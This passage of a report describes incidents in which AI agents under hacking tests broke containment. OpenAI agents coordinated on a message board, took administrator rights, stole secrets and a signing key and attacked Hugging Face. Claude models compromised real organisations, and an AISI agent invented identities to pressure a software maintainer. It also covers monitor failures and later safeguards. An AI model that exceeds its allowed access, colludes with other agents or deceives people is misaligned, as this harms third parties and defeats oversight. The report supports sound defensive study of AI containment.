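Isolation seems to have held at Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code. Agents took over one customer's program, which anyone on the internet could use without logging in, and launched further attacks from it. Modal said its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The incident was a weak test of that isolation, because the agents apparently wanted a convenient internet connection rather than other customers' data.

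### Missed warnings

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI had several chances to find out earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to be stopped.

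The agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or its significance.

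Another alert, on 19 July, did lead OpenAI to stop the tests. The monitoring tool raised it at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained administrator rights over a cluster. They also set up public entry points that may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. Some of their access came from a signing key that agents had stolen earlier. A copy of the key was still in the package service, which still accepted new tokens signed with it.

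OpenAI's monitoring detected the agents in both June and July. The greater weakness was that people either did not act on the alerts or took hours to do so, and by then agents had reached part of the control plane that was supposed to confine them.

### What METR's investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

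The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and every major coordinator of the attack was gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. If they are right, an accident may have limited the damage as much as any security control did.

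The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it made errors.

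OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say they noted any important removal. Their investigation did not cover the events in May, the compromise of OpenAI's own network after 13 July, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs. The account of which security boundaries failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings.

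### Tests with an open network

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking skills for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

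In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

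The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused it in January, also in an Irregular test, and it had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

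Irregular's tests for other developers had the same problem. OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July that a test had been connected to the internet by mistake and that a fictional target's name had again matched a real domain. Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal environment.

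UK AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

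The agents ran in virtual machines and did not try to escape from them. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July through general security monitoring, which flagged unusual outgoing traffic. AISI then shut everything down within an hour.

### How far misconfiguration explains the incidents

The agents in Irregular's tests got online because the test environments were misconfigured. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right, since the models used an open connection and did not have to break anything. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) points out that three developers' models had compromised outside organisations while one small company was testing them. A mistake by a shared supplier can affect all its customers, much as a cloud provider's wrong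 setting can affect every tenant.

The companies don't fully agree about what went wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, whose fictional company shared its name with a real domain. But Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents came from a different scenario, and neither the malicious package nor the scan of 9,000 targets depended on a shared name. The open connection explains the incidents better than the name does, and either company could have found it by checking before the tests began.

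The explanation does not fit the other two main cases. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, and its agents found previously unknown flaws in the one service they could use. AISI's network worked as planned. ComplexDiscovery (2026) argues that it is wrong to treat the disclosures as one repeated failure, and adds a case from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, where the list of permitted connections was too broad.

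A more likely common factor is that the agent could not complete its exercise as intended. ExploitGym has 898 exercises, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the model attacked outsiders after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules. This factor doesn't explain every case either, because other AISI agents had the instructions they needed and still broke the rules.

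Misconfiguration also doesn't explain why the models kept going when they saw signs that their targets were real. In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend, but it later withdrew that judgement. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased model that had stopped by itself continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

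These incidents were rare in one set of tests and common in another. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. AISI's tests had 10 in 122, and Mythos 5 alone had 9 in 43, about a fifth. The comparison is rough because many of Anthropic's runs may have had no working connection and its first search missed a case. But it shows that a low average across many tests can hide a high rate for one model on one task.

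Products that run agents' code for customers have also had flaws. A flaw in Microsoft Copilot's code sandbox became public in August 2026, and one in Vercel Sandbox's network filter became public in October. Vercel Sandbox runs on Firecracker microVMs, but a microVM cannot compensate for a faulty network filter.

### Ordinary errors or a limit of security

Irregular thinks existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind if they had been better implemented. It told Reuters the Meta case did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Its tests also led models to attack a real website, which it says lacked several common protections. On this view, the remedy is to close the network, check that it is closed, and watch the logs.

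Much of the OpenAI incident also looks like ordinary error that a careful security team would recognise without knowing anything about AI. Until July, many agents shared credentials for the package service. One server ran a kernel with a publicly known flaw, a stolen signing key kept working, and staff let the tests continue after an alert.

However, fixing known mistakes would not have removed unknown flaws. OpenAI's agents found at least three of these in the package service in under three weeks, and they got back online within two days after it was rebuilt. Human attackers also find unknown flaws, but few organisations have hundreds of attackers working together inside their systems. If operators fix each flaw only after an agent has used it, better security delays the agents but does not contain them. Irregular concedes that better use of existing safeguards may not be enough as models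 get stronger.

The AISI incident is the hardest to prevent with better isolation, because the sandbox held and the agents used a connection they were allowed to use. An operator who has to give an agent broad internet access can monitor and restrict it, but much of the protection then depends on how the agent chooses to behave. Anthropic draws this conclusion from its own incidents, even though a closed network would have prevented them. It says that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers, and that Claude should behave well when the others fail.

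Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack on Hugging Face implied. In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's sandboxing and how it authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

The two views are compatible but lead to different priorities. Closing the connection in Irregular's tests would have been easy and sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary precautions would have made the attack harder and given staff more time, but an agent able to find new flaws could still have escaped through any complicated service it was allowed to use. Replacing that service with a fixed set of software and no outside connection would have removed this escape route but made the agents less useful.

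### Measures adopted since

On 20 July OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every workload in the research system where the incident happened. It later removed the package service from that system. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and tools that let staff stop every test of a given type at once.

The changes to monitoring may matter more, given how the earlier alerts were handled. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, they would probably have stopped the tests on 27 June. OpenAI is also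 working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

In August, OpenAI's evidence that these measures work came mostly from its own tests on records of the incident. It estimated that the monitors would have raised the alarm before the breach, and found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. But OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so they may do worse on unfamiliar behaviour.

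OpenAI also reported that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that its ordinary products use. If that reduction applied evenly, there would have been about seven attackers instead of 700. A few attackers could still do serious harm, because a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into its systems. A much smaller group might never have formed a working message board, though.

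The microVMs themselves warrant less confidence, because agents escaped from some in the exercise that DIGIT reported. This is a reason to keep the second set of network controls outside the sandbox, as OpenAI plans to do.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes similar changes at Anthropic. A classifier now monitors high-risk tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to external harm.

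Outside companies that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow a set of rules. By default the test environment has no internet access, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and tell the model what it may not do. Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" over a statement that there is no access, because that statement may be false. AISI now requires a positive reason for allowing internet access and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

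Anthropic's tests of its own measures gave mixed results. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, but the monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four. In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Even at the lower rate, a sandbox containing such a model would have to withstand an attack in almost one run out of three.
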